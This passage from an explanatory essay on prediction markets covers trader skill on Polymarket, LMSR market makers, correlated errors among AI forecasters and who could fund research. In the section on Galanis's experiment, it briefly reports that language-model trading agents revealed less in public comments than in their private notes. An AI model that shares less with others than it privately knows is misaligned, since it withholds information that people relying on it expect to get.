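In quiet periods, slow takers saved about a third of a cent, much less than the fall in the spread. When news broke, their costs went up while everyone else's went down. Dalen designed the simulation to illustrate how such differences could arise and how to measure them, so these figures are not evidence about Kalshi or Polymarket.

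Even on these numbers, slow takers gain overall unless more than about 52% of their trades happen during news shocks. Someone who buys an election contract and waits would probably benefit from the narrower spread, but someone who bets during a football match might not, because every score is news and people watching a delayed broadcast learn of it late.

Exchanges could find out by comparing contracts that gained official market makers at different times, much as Hendershott and colleagues compared shares that switched to automatic quotes at different times. Dalen recommends a version of this test that focuses first on scheduled news, such as inflation reports. Public records are enough to measure spreads and the prices takers paid, but researchers would also need account records from the exchanges to work out who gained from the change.

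## How well markets full of machines pool information

Even when somebody pays for research, a market still has to combine what different traders find, and it is unclear how many traders that takes. According to *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, a few traders may hold the information, or it may be spread among so many that only a large crowd has all of it.

The source of a market's accuracy matters for premise 5. If a few experts produce most of it, machines could replace those experts, and casual traders would matter only for their money. If it comes from facts scattered among many traders, the market would lose information when those traders leave.

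### The skilled 3% on Polymarket

Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025, to find the source of the market's accuracy. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains how they separated skill from luck. For each account, they kept the size, price and time of every trade but picked at random whether the account had bought or sold. They switched the directions of trades on the same event together, since buying YES on Trump and NO on Harris is effectively one bet. They repeated this 10,000 times and called the account skilled if its actual profit beat more than 95% of the random results.

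Someone who makes ten equal bets at 50 cents has to win at least nine to pass. A person who guesses would win eight or more 5.5% of the time, slightly too often, and nine or more 1.1% of the time.

| Group | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners (profits that luck could explain) | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers (losses that bad luck could explain) | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers (worse than 95% of random results) | 6.4% |
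| Market makers | 0.1% |

The 3% figure alone is weak evidence of skill, because up to 5% of people who guess would also pass. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found more convincing evidence by classifying accounts on some of their events and then testing them on the others. Of the accounts that passed the first time, 44% passed again, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. Large profits were a poor sign of skill. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random results, and that about 60% of lucky winners lost money on the other set of events.

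The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome, and prices were closer to the outcome when these accounts did more of the trading. Gómez-Cram concludes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the majority provide most of the volume and fund the informed minority with their losses, but do not make prices more accurate.

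Much of the majority's money does not reach informed traders, though. Skilled winners and market makers together collected just over 30% of all gains, and lucky winners collected nearly all the rest. The skilled share should grow over time as lucky winners lose their gains. Some accounts that look lucky may belong to good forecasters who made too few bets to pass the test.

The test also does not show what a trader's skill consists of, or whether the trader is a person or a program. Nechepurenko points out that a skilled account could belong to a bettor who follows injury news, a weather modeller or someone with classified information. Gómez-Cram and colleagues have not released separate results for sports, politics and crypto. A trader who regularly pays 48 cents for contracts worth 50 would also pass eventually, without forecasting better than the market.

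A small group of traders also dominated Kalshi's 2024 election markets, where Crane and Strumpf found that people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. Casual traders tended to bet the way their neighbourhoods voted, but these active traders did not. Crane and Strumpf argue that prices are accurate when such traders can bet large amounts. PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, had a Brier score of 0.219 for the presidential race (lower is better), while four market forecasts without that limit scored between 0.166 and 0.185. But this was a single race, and because Trump won, any market that leaned further towards him would have scored better.

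### Keeping only the best forecasters

Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock tested how accuracy changes when most of the crowd is removed, using data on 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions from a four-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that accuracy improved by about 14% to 18% when they took the most accurate 2% from one year, about 26 people, and used only those people in later years. It made no difference whether they picked them by results in a market or in a poll.

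A small elite can forecast better than the crowd it came from, at least when a government agency pays for the forecasts. Hanson doubts that this would work in an unsubsidised market, because the elite would have too few weaker traders to win money from. He also worries that whoever chose the elite would be pressured to favour insiders. Choosing programs is easier than choosing people, since ForecastBench and Metaculus already score programs publicly.

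### An experiment with three AI traders

Good forecasters can still fail to learn from each other's trades. Galanis tested this with groups of three AI agents, each of which held part of the answer to a question such as whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country would exceed 1 million. Each fact had a 50% chance of being true, and the three together settled the question. There were four versions:

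| Version | Each agent knows | YES pays £1 if | The truth | Correct price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All three are true | £1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | Two are true | 0 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All three are true | £1 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | All three are true | 0 |

The agents took turns trading with an automated market maker that used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. This formula sets the price from the number of shares the market maker has sold:

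price of YES = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.01 × (YES sold − NO sold)))

When the price is 50p, buying 110 YES shares costs about £69 and raises the price to 75p. An agent that cares only about the current round does best by trading until the price equals its own estimate. If the price goes from 50p to the correct value, the market maker loses about £69 in total. The agents can therefore profit as a group without noise traders, so Galanis can study how well they pool information separately from who pays for it.

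With some contracts, even perfectly rational traders would fail to pool their information. Suppose a contract pays $1 if exactly one of two committee members votes yes. Alice knows how one will vote, Bob knows how the other will, and each gives the unknown vote a 50% chance of being yes. Whichever vote Alice knows about, yes or no, she estimates a 50% chance that the contract pays, and so does Bob. Neither has a reason to move the price from 50 cents, although their combined information would tell them whether the contract pays.

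Ostrovsky (2012) calls a contract separable if traders cannot get stuck like this. While its value is still uncertain, there is always a trader who might know something that would justify a different price. Ostrovsky proved that rational traders eventually bring the price of a separable contract to its correct value, even if they plan ahead and try to hide what they know. All four of Galanis's contracts are separable, so rational agents should succeed on every version.

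In the hard version, the first agent knows that one fact is true. The other two are both true a quarter of the time, so it sets the price at 25p. The second agent can infer that the first agent's fact is true, because otherwise the price would be zero, so it raises the price to 50p. The third agent now knows all three facts and raises the price to £1.

The very hard version requires learning from a price that stays the same. Call the facts A, B and C. The first agent knows B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. The first sees that both its facts are true, so YES pays only if A is false, and it sets the price at 50p. Everyone can then rule out that B and C are both false, because YES could not pay in that case. The second agent leaves the price at 50p. If C were false, this agent would know that B was true, and so would know the answer and move the price. Leaving the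 price alone therefore reveals that C is true. The third agent can now conclude that all three facts are true, and should cut the price to zero.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight language models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight teams each consisted of three copies of one model, and four mixed different models. The median probability assigned to the correct answer was nearly 100% in the easy and medium versions, about 75% in the hard version and 50% in the very hard one, no better than chance. Agents lost an average of £46 each, but would have gained an average of £25 if they had pooled their information perfectly.

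Several changes that might have helped had no clear effect. Galanis varied the number of rounds from three to nine, told some agents to think about future profits, and let agents post public comments in half the markets. Three honest comments would have solved any version, but the agents usually revealed less in public than in their private notes. In another 1,728 markets, agents first read a summary of the earlier results, but these markets were no more accurate. More capable teams mainly avoided extreme errors, such as a price near £1 for a contract worth nothing.

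In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Markets that ended within 10p of the correct price | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Two-thirds of the April teams' very hard markets ended near 50p, and about 10% ended near £1. Across all the January teams, 30% had ended near £1. A price near 50p is useless to someone who relies on it, but it is safer than a wrong price near £1.

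People find such puzzles hard too, and in earlier experiments they rarely managed more than two steps of reasoning about others. Galanis also cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, where prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. The AI agents may therefore be no worse than the traders they would replace. Newer models may already do better, and an ordinary program could solve all four versions by listing the eight possible combinations and crossing off those that are ruled out. But real traders rarely know who holds which facts, so they usually can't make such a list.

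Agents can also pay too much attention to each other's behaviour. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had groups of six language models predict the price of an asset whose dividends made it worth 60. Higher predictions raised the price. Some models kept it near 60, while others drove it above 300. Mixed groups sometimes produced bubbles even when only a minority of their models did so on their own, because advanced models learned to follow the trend. Bubbles in event contracts are more limited, since the contracts can never be worth more than a dollar and soon settle at their true value. The experiment also rewarded models for predicting the next price, whereas a trader who holds an event contract to the end is paid according to the outcome.

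### When machines make the same mistakes

Averaging forecasts works because different people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each one's errors have variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. As a share of one forecaster's error variance, this leaves:

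| Forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 19.0% | 64.0% | 79.3% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 60.4% | 77.2% |

Two forecasters with unrelated errors would leave 50%, so they would beat a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives for people. The real gap is probably smaller, because Spiro measured errors against outcomes of 0 or 1. Two forecasters who correctly gave every event a 50% chance would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1. The models are also old now.

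All three models overestimated the chance of YES, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Kalshi's takers make the same mistake. If they delegated their trading to models like these, they might keep overpaying for YES and funding the market with their losses.

Newer models still tend to agree. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 questions and found that the best combination of five forecasts used four different models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combined score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because other models gave nearly the same answers.

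When models disagree, their average forecast has a lower squared error than the models do on average. For example, if two models forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging doesn't reduce error if the models always agree.

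Shared errors also appear when models trade. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market with ten AI agents and the same type of automated market maker that Galanis used. All ten agents were right together or wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, which would be on about one question in 300.

Agreement among the models is harmless if they are right. In a simulation from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices tracked the asset's true value more closely as language models with accurate information replaced noise traders. But the simulated market maker kept the same spread throughout, so the result doesn't show whether a real market maker could afford to stay after the noise traders left.

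Machines can be made less alike. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion improves the forecasts of groups that mix different models, but not of groups made up of copies of one model. Giving each agent different evidence also helps prevent herding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. That survey found no study that measures herding among AI agents in live trading.

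Traders in a market can also profit by correcting a shared mistake, a protection that a simple average lacks. Suppose 100 programs each mistakenly buy or sell about 10 contracts. If their mistakes are independent, most cancel out, and the typical gap between buying and selling is 100 contracts. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, the gap is about 777. With uncertainty of 20 cents about the contract's value, Kyle's formula implies that a forecaster who does not share the mistake would earn about $78 on average in the correlated case, compared with $10 in the independent one.

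Machines with shared errors would partly replace casual traders as a source of funding, at least until their owners tired of losing money. But the market would need traders who do not rely on the same models and public information.

### What machines cannot read

Some of those traders would be people who know things nobody has written down. Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for insiders among accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event and then stopped. They flagged 1,950 accounts that had traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000. The median profit was $2,758. Such accounts usually can't pass the skill test, because one good bet could be luck.

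According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as far per dollar as skilled traders did, but on too few events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. Nechepurenko warns that some of them may belong to new users who made one lucky bet. The rule also selects accounts that made money, so one would expect their trades to predict outcomes. Still, in April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket.

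Insiders would still want to trade in a market full of machines, but they might have nobody to trade with. Automated market makers, like those in Glosten and Milgrom's model, would have reason to withdraw from contracts whose outcome somebody already knows.

Most local knowledge is much weaker than an insider's. Suppose the best public forecast gives a candidate a 60% chance, and a campaign volunteer has heard things on doorsteps that should raise it to 65%. If a YES contract costs 62 cents and the fee is about 1.65 cents, the volunteer can expect to gain about $1.35 on a hundred contracts. The volunteer may also not know whether the price already reflects what other volunteers have heard. Many people in this position would trade only if they enjoyed it, so some of this information probably reaches the market through people who bet for fun.

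Delegating trades to software could preserve some of this information. The volunteer could describe those conversations to a program, which would calculate how much they should change the estimate and whether a trade was worth the fee. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate. If people shared such facts with their software, automated trading could add information to the market that they would not have traded on themselves.

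### Manipulators and lasting price shocks

Someone who wants a candidate to look popular may buy YES shares at any price. In a model by Hanson and Oprea (2009), such trading can make the market more accurate, because the manipulator loses money to informed traders, which gives them more reason to do research. The result holds only if other traders do not know the manipulator's target price.

Under Kyle's formula, a manipulator's orders could make a forecast worth producing. With 100 contracts of noise trading and 20 cents of uncertainty about a contract's value, a forecast earns $10, so nobody would pay $40 to produce it. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders add another 400 contracts of noise, total noise rises to about 412, because the variances of independent noise add. The forecast then earns about $41, just enough to cover its $40 cost.

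This protection works only if somebody responds. Galanis reports that Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly moved prices in 817 prediction markets with human traders, and that the effect was still present after 60 days. In Galanis's own experiment, starting the price at 30p, 50p or 70p made no difference on average. But those agents already had private information and could trade with a subsidised market maker. In an ordinary market, a trader who finds a strange price has to work out whether it is a mistake or a sign that someone knows more.

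Programs that use the market price as evidence would make shocks last longer. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates herding traders, who move their own estimates towards the price even after a large trader has pushed it away from the truth.

Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents and someone pushes the price to 70. A program whose own research points to 50% will sell YES until the expected gain no longer covers Kalshi's general taker fee, at about 52 cents. If it gives the market price half the weight in its estimate, and updates that estimate as the price falls, it stops at about 53.5 cents. If it gives the price 90% of the weight, it stops at about 66. That much weight is usually sensible, because general models add so little information to the market price. But if every program used it, most of the error would remain until someone with independent information traded.

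## Who could pay if casual traders stopped

A trader with independent information can correct a price that every program has copied, but someone has to pay enough to make finding that information worthwhile. If casual traders stopped losing money, that payment would have to come from a sponsor, hedgers, the exchange or people who use the forecasts.

### A sponsor with a fixed budget

A sponsor can set up an automated market maker, which always offers to trade, and accept that it will probably lose money. The usual pricing formula is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which Galanis used for the AI agents. It rests on a cost function. If traders hold Y contracts on YES and N contracts on NO, then:

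C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trade costs the difference between C after it and C before it. The price of YES at any moment is:

e^(Y/b) ÷ (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much trading it takes to move the price. Suppose b is $1,000 and the market opens at 50 cents. C starts at 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. A forecaster who puts the chance of YES at 70% buys 847 contracts for $511, which raises the price to 70 cents. The forecaster gains $336 if the event happens and loses $511 if it does not. If 70% is right, the forecaster gains $82 on average, all of it from the sponsor.

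The sponsor can never lose more than $693. Traders as a group have paid C minus $693, and if the event happens they collect Y dollars. C is always larger than Y, so they cannot profit by more than $693, and the same limit applies if the event doesn't happen. With n possible outcomes that start out equally likely, the limit is b × ln n, so the sponsor of a ten-candidate race could lose up to $2,303.

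A larger b lets people trade more before the price moves, which makes research more profitable:

| b | Sponsor's largest possible loss | Price after someone buys 100 YES at 50 cents | Average profit from correctly moving the price to 70 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69 | 73.1 cents | $8 |
| $1,000 | $693 | 52.5 cents | $82 |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | 50.2 cents | $823 |

Chen and Pennock study the same trade-off between liquidity and worst-case loss in a broader class of market makers. If one forecaster's research typically moves the estimate by 20 points, a sponsor needs a b of about $486 to cover research that costs $40, and could lose up to $337. To cover a $5 automated forecast, the sponsor needs a b of only $61 and could lose up to $42. To cover a $10,000 private poll, the sponsor would have to risk losing about $84,000.

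The sponsor's cost does not depend on how much people trade. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so only the first and last prices affect the sponsor's total cost. Suppose a casual bettor pushes the price from 50 to 70 cents for no good reason and a forecaster pushes it back. If the true chance is 50%, the bettor loses $87 on average, the forecaster gains $87 and the sponsor pays nothing.

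*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) presents the subsidy as an answer to the no-trade theorem. With a subsidy, traders' gains no longer have to add up to zero, so Alice can expect to profit from her weather model even if everyone else is rational. She also doesn't need to find someone like Bob to bet against her. On an ordinary exchange, if only one person knows something about a question and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, nobody will trade with that person.

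A sponsor can still end up paying traders for speed. Feil and Nendel (2026) point out in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* that an automated market maker's price changes only when somebody trades, whereas makers on an order book can cancel their offers. If the price is a correct 70 cents when the result comes out, the first trader to react collects $611 on average, over seven times what the forecaster earned. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) treats losses on outdated prices as the subsidy that informed traders receive, and looks for designs that make those losses more even. If the announcement is scheduled, the sponsor can avoid these losses by closing the market beforehand.

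Experience suggests that sponsors are most valuable in thin markets. According to Overcoming Bias, forecasters in the US intelligence tournament who traded under Hanson's rule were more accurate than those who used an order book, mainly when there were few traders. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that a sponsor is worth its cost when trading partners are scarce, as they would be again if casual traders left.

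But liquidity can only partly substitute for research. In simulations for *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), perfecting liquidity before anything else raised the market's score by 0.37, while improving information first raised it by 0.09. When each was improved last, liquidity added nothing and information added 0.33. More information does little good if nobody can afford to trade on it, but once trading is cheap, a sponsor may get more from funding research.

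### Where informed traders would go

A sponsored market could also run beside an ordinary order book. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) models this arrangement. YES starts at 50 cents, and news will raise or lower its fair value by a known amount, say 10 cents. Makers on the order book must post their orders before the news and cannot cancel them. If they offered YES at 55 cents, informed traders would buy it whenever good news made it worth 60. The makers therefore sell only at 60 cents or more and buy only at 40 or less, where informed traders have nothing to gain.

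The automated market maker cannot protect itself this way. After good news, informed traders buy from it until its price reaches 60 cents, earning $20 on average if b is $1,000 and there are no fees. Then traders who overvalue one side arrive. The most eager will pay the order book's prices, and the market makers there profit by holding the other side until the event is decided. Others trade with the automated market maker, which recovers some of its loss.

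Zang and colleagues prove that traders divide in this way under the model's assumptions. They also assume, rather than prove, that biased traders lose enough to make the automated market maker profitable. Real makers, however, can cancel their offers, and they sometimes lose to informed takers, as they did on Kalshi's Netflix contract. Without biased traders, makers on the order book would have no income and would leave. The sponsor would then have to pay all of the informed traders' profits, but that cost has a limit, so the sponsored market could survive.

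*Prediction-Market Seed Capital Recovery from Noise-Dominant Flow* (2026) also studies how sponsors can recover their money from uninformed traders. Such schemes make a subsidy cheaper while casual traders remain, but they cannot replace those traders.

Zang and colleagues' measurements are narrower than their proof. They examined 738,393 Polymarket trades from about 24 hours, on 275 contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. Makers finished $45,300 ahead and retail traders $66,700 behind. Persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit when contracts settled and the rest from buying and selling before then. These results fit the idea that makers depend on biased demand for their profit, but the data included no automated market maker, so they cannot show that informed traders would prefer one.

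The direction of the bias also varied. Contracts priced near 29 cents won about 7% of the time in markets whose price trended and about 37% of the time in markets whose price kept reversing. Part of this difference may come from sorting markets by how their prices moved, because the underdog is more likely to lose when the price moves steadily one way.

Zang and colleagues also found a possible advantage of sponsored markets in data from 16,036 Polymarket events with two to ten outcomes. Exactly one outcome wins, so a full set of YES contracts is worth $1, and under Hanson's rule it would cost $1 before fees. The set cost more on separate order books, and their estimate implies that the excess was about 10 cents larger with ten outcomes than with two. The pattern disappeared when they required the latest trade in every contract to be for at least 100 shares, so it may matter only to people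 who trade small amounts.

Zang and Andrade work for Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its own market, Delphi, uses Hanson's rule, according to Gensyn's *Delphi LMSR Technical Report* (2025).

### Hedgers instead of gamblers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and an investor in Polymarket, argued in February 2026 that exchanges should care who loses the money. MyToken's *Ethereum Co-Founder Warns Prediction Markets Are Sliding into “Corposlop”* lists his three kinds of loser: naive traders, people who buy information by running automated market makers at a loss, and hedgers.

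Buterin sees nothing morally wrong with taking money from people with "dumb opinions", but he calls depending on them too much "cursed". In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Ethereum Creator Starting to Think This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might be Gambling*, he writes that an exchange that does so has a reason to seek them out and build a community that encourages their opinions. He prefers hedgers because they get something they want for their money. For example, an investor whose biotech shares would fall if a certain candidate won could buy YES on that candidate.

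Vitalik Buterin's larger proposal would create contracts on the prices of goods and services in each region. An AI model on each user's device would analyze that person's spending and suggest a basket of contracts to cover future expenses, as The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026) describes.

Hedging would have to be common to pay for much research. If hedgers pay 2 cents more than a contract is worth, they have to buy 500,000 contracts to pay for a $10,000 poll. Some of that premium would go to market makers for bearing risk. In Kyle's model, predictable hedging also does little to hide a forecaster's trades, because market makers can adjust for it.

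The AI models that choose the baskets could also shop around for the best price, which would keep the premium low. Hedgers would fund markets only on questions that affect their finances. They might pay for good forecasts of rents and food prices, but they have little reason to bet on whether a scientific finding will hold up.

### What exchanges can pay for

When an exchange holds money for years without paying interest, hedgers and forecasters give up the roughly 4% a year they could have earned on a bond. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Feil and Nendel report that Polymarket was paying 3.25% a year on some long-dated contracts in July 2026.

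*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the idea with language models as traders. The models put 74.9% of their wealth into a market that settled in four days, but only 16.9% into one that took two years. Paying interest on positions raised the two-year share to 61.6%. The longer wait made prices less accurate by just 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of that loss.

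An earlier study of real markets found much larger errors, of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Maresca suggests researchers may have overstated the problem, but language models may also be more willing than people to correct small errors in a distant contract. Interest makes it cheaper to trade on a forecast but doesn't pay anyone to produce one, because everyone who holds a position earns it, whether or not their forecast is good.

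Exchanges also reward makers. Kalshi offers them payments and lower fees, and The Block reports that Jump Trading, a large trading firm, agreed to make markets on both Kalshi and Polymarket in return for stakes in the companies. Like a larger b, such rewards can help informed takers by letting them buy more before the price moves. But makers may collect rewards in quiet periods and cancel their offers when news is due.

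The money for these rewards comes from fees or from the exchange's owners. Fees would shrink if casual traders left, and owners are unlikely to pay for long unless they expect customers to return.

### Why readers don't pay

Organisations that need forecasts could pay for them directly, and some have. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that ran from September 2011 to May 2013. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAGGRE had about 300 users a month and covered about 100 questions at a time. DAGGRE paid its users, but not according to how well they forecast. IARPA also funded a successor on science and technology, SciCast, which planned for about 3,000 unpaid users a month.

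Demand for market forecasts has been weak even when they were free. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) describes the weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations that Kalshi listed in 2021. The contracts averaged $8,000 in trading each, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted the prices. The price of one contract implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level. A week later, the Omicron variant hit and cases passed that level.

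The essay's author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and so has an interest in finding fault with prediction markets. But the author also reports a result that is discouraging for anyone who sells forecasts, including FutureSearch. Metaculus, where the author used to work, produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with little effect on institutions.

News organisations want prediction market prices. CNBC, CNN and Dow Jones have agreed to carry data from Kalshi or Polymarket, according to *Prediction Markets as “Truth Machines”* (2026). Their audiences can read the prices without paying the traders who made them accurate.

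Economists call paying for a forecast that everyone can use a public-good problem. Suppose 100 shipping firms would each save $500 if they had a better forecast of whether a strait will close, and the research costs $10,000. Together they would save $50,000, but no firm will spend $10,000 to save $500, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. Casual bettors get around the problem by accident, because they pay to bet and everyone else can read the price for free.

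A government, a foundation or a trade association could pay on behalf of many readers. A single large firm might also find a forecast worth the whole cost, but it would then have a reason to keep the forecast from competitors. MyToken reports that Buterin also sees the public-good problem as an obstacle for buyers of information.

### Who would choose the elite

A sponsor might want to pay only the best forecasters, since a small elite did better than the wider crowd in the intelligence tournament. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson considered applying this idea to the stock market. People would compete with pretend trades, and only the top 2% or so could then speculate with real money. Hedgers would trade separately, in infrequent auctions of little use to anyone with fresh news.

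With the weaker speculators gone, somebody would have to subsidise the market, perhaps through automated market makers.

Money would not solve the problem of selecting elite traders. Contestants could secretly buy winning trades from others to qualify. Whoever chose the elite would also face more pressure if market prices influenced law or public policy. Hanson therefore recommends letting as many people as possible trade in public markets, including foreigners, but is more open to restrictions in privately run markets. A company that picks bad forecasters for its own use mostly harms itself, while a biased public price can mislead everyone who relies on it.

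One reader of the blog objected that a sponsor first needs an open market to identify elite forecasters. Public tournaments can help identify them, but a good record on elections does not guarantee good forecasts of epidemics.

### Asking the best systems directly

The cheapest option is to skip the market and ask an AI forecasting system. FutureSearch's forecast for Alexander cost $8, while a sponsored market with a b of $1,000 could cost $693. According to an essay in Asterisk, most people would prefer a chatbot's answer even if it were less accurate, because a chatbot can explain its reasoning, answer follow-up questions and discuss matters that no contract could settle. The essay also describes a continuing role for public markets, whose prices give people a shared reference point and attract news coverage.

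In a prediction market, an outsider who knows better can profit by correcting a wrong forecast. A buyer who only asks an automated forecaster loses that check and may not discover an error until it is too late. Asking several forecasters helps less if they make the same mistakes. Some forecasters also rely on market prices, so closing the markets would make them less useful.

A sponsor can keep the contest at a lower average cost by opening an automated market at a system's forecast. This follows Hanson's advice to start from the sponsor's own best estimate, so that the sponsor pays only for improvements. Suppose b is $1,000 and the system gives a candidate a 60% chance. A campaign volunteer who correctly puts the chance at 65% can earn about $5 on average by moving the price. If the forecast is 90% and the correct chance is 50%, an outsider who knows this can earn about $511 on average.

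If nobody can improve on the system's answer, and the market closes before the result is known, the sponsor should pay little beyond the original $8. But a market that opens at 90 cents can cost the sponsor up to $2,303 if the event does not happen, compared with $693 for one that opens at 50 cents.
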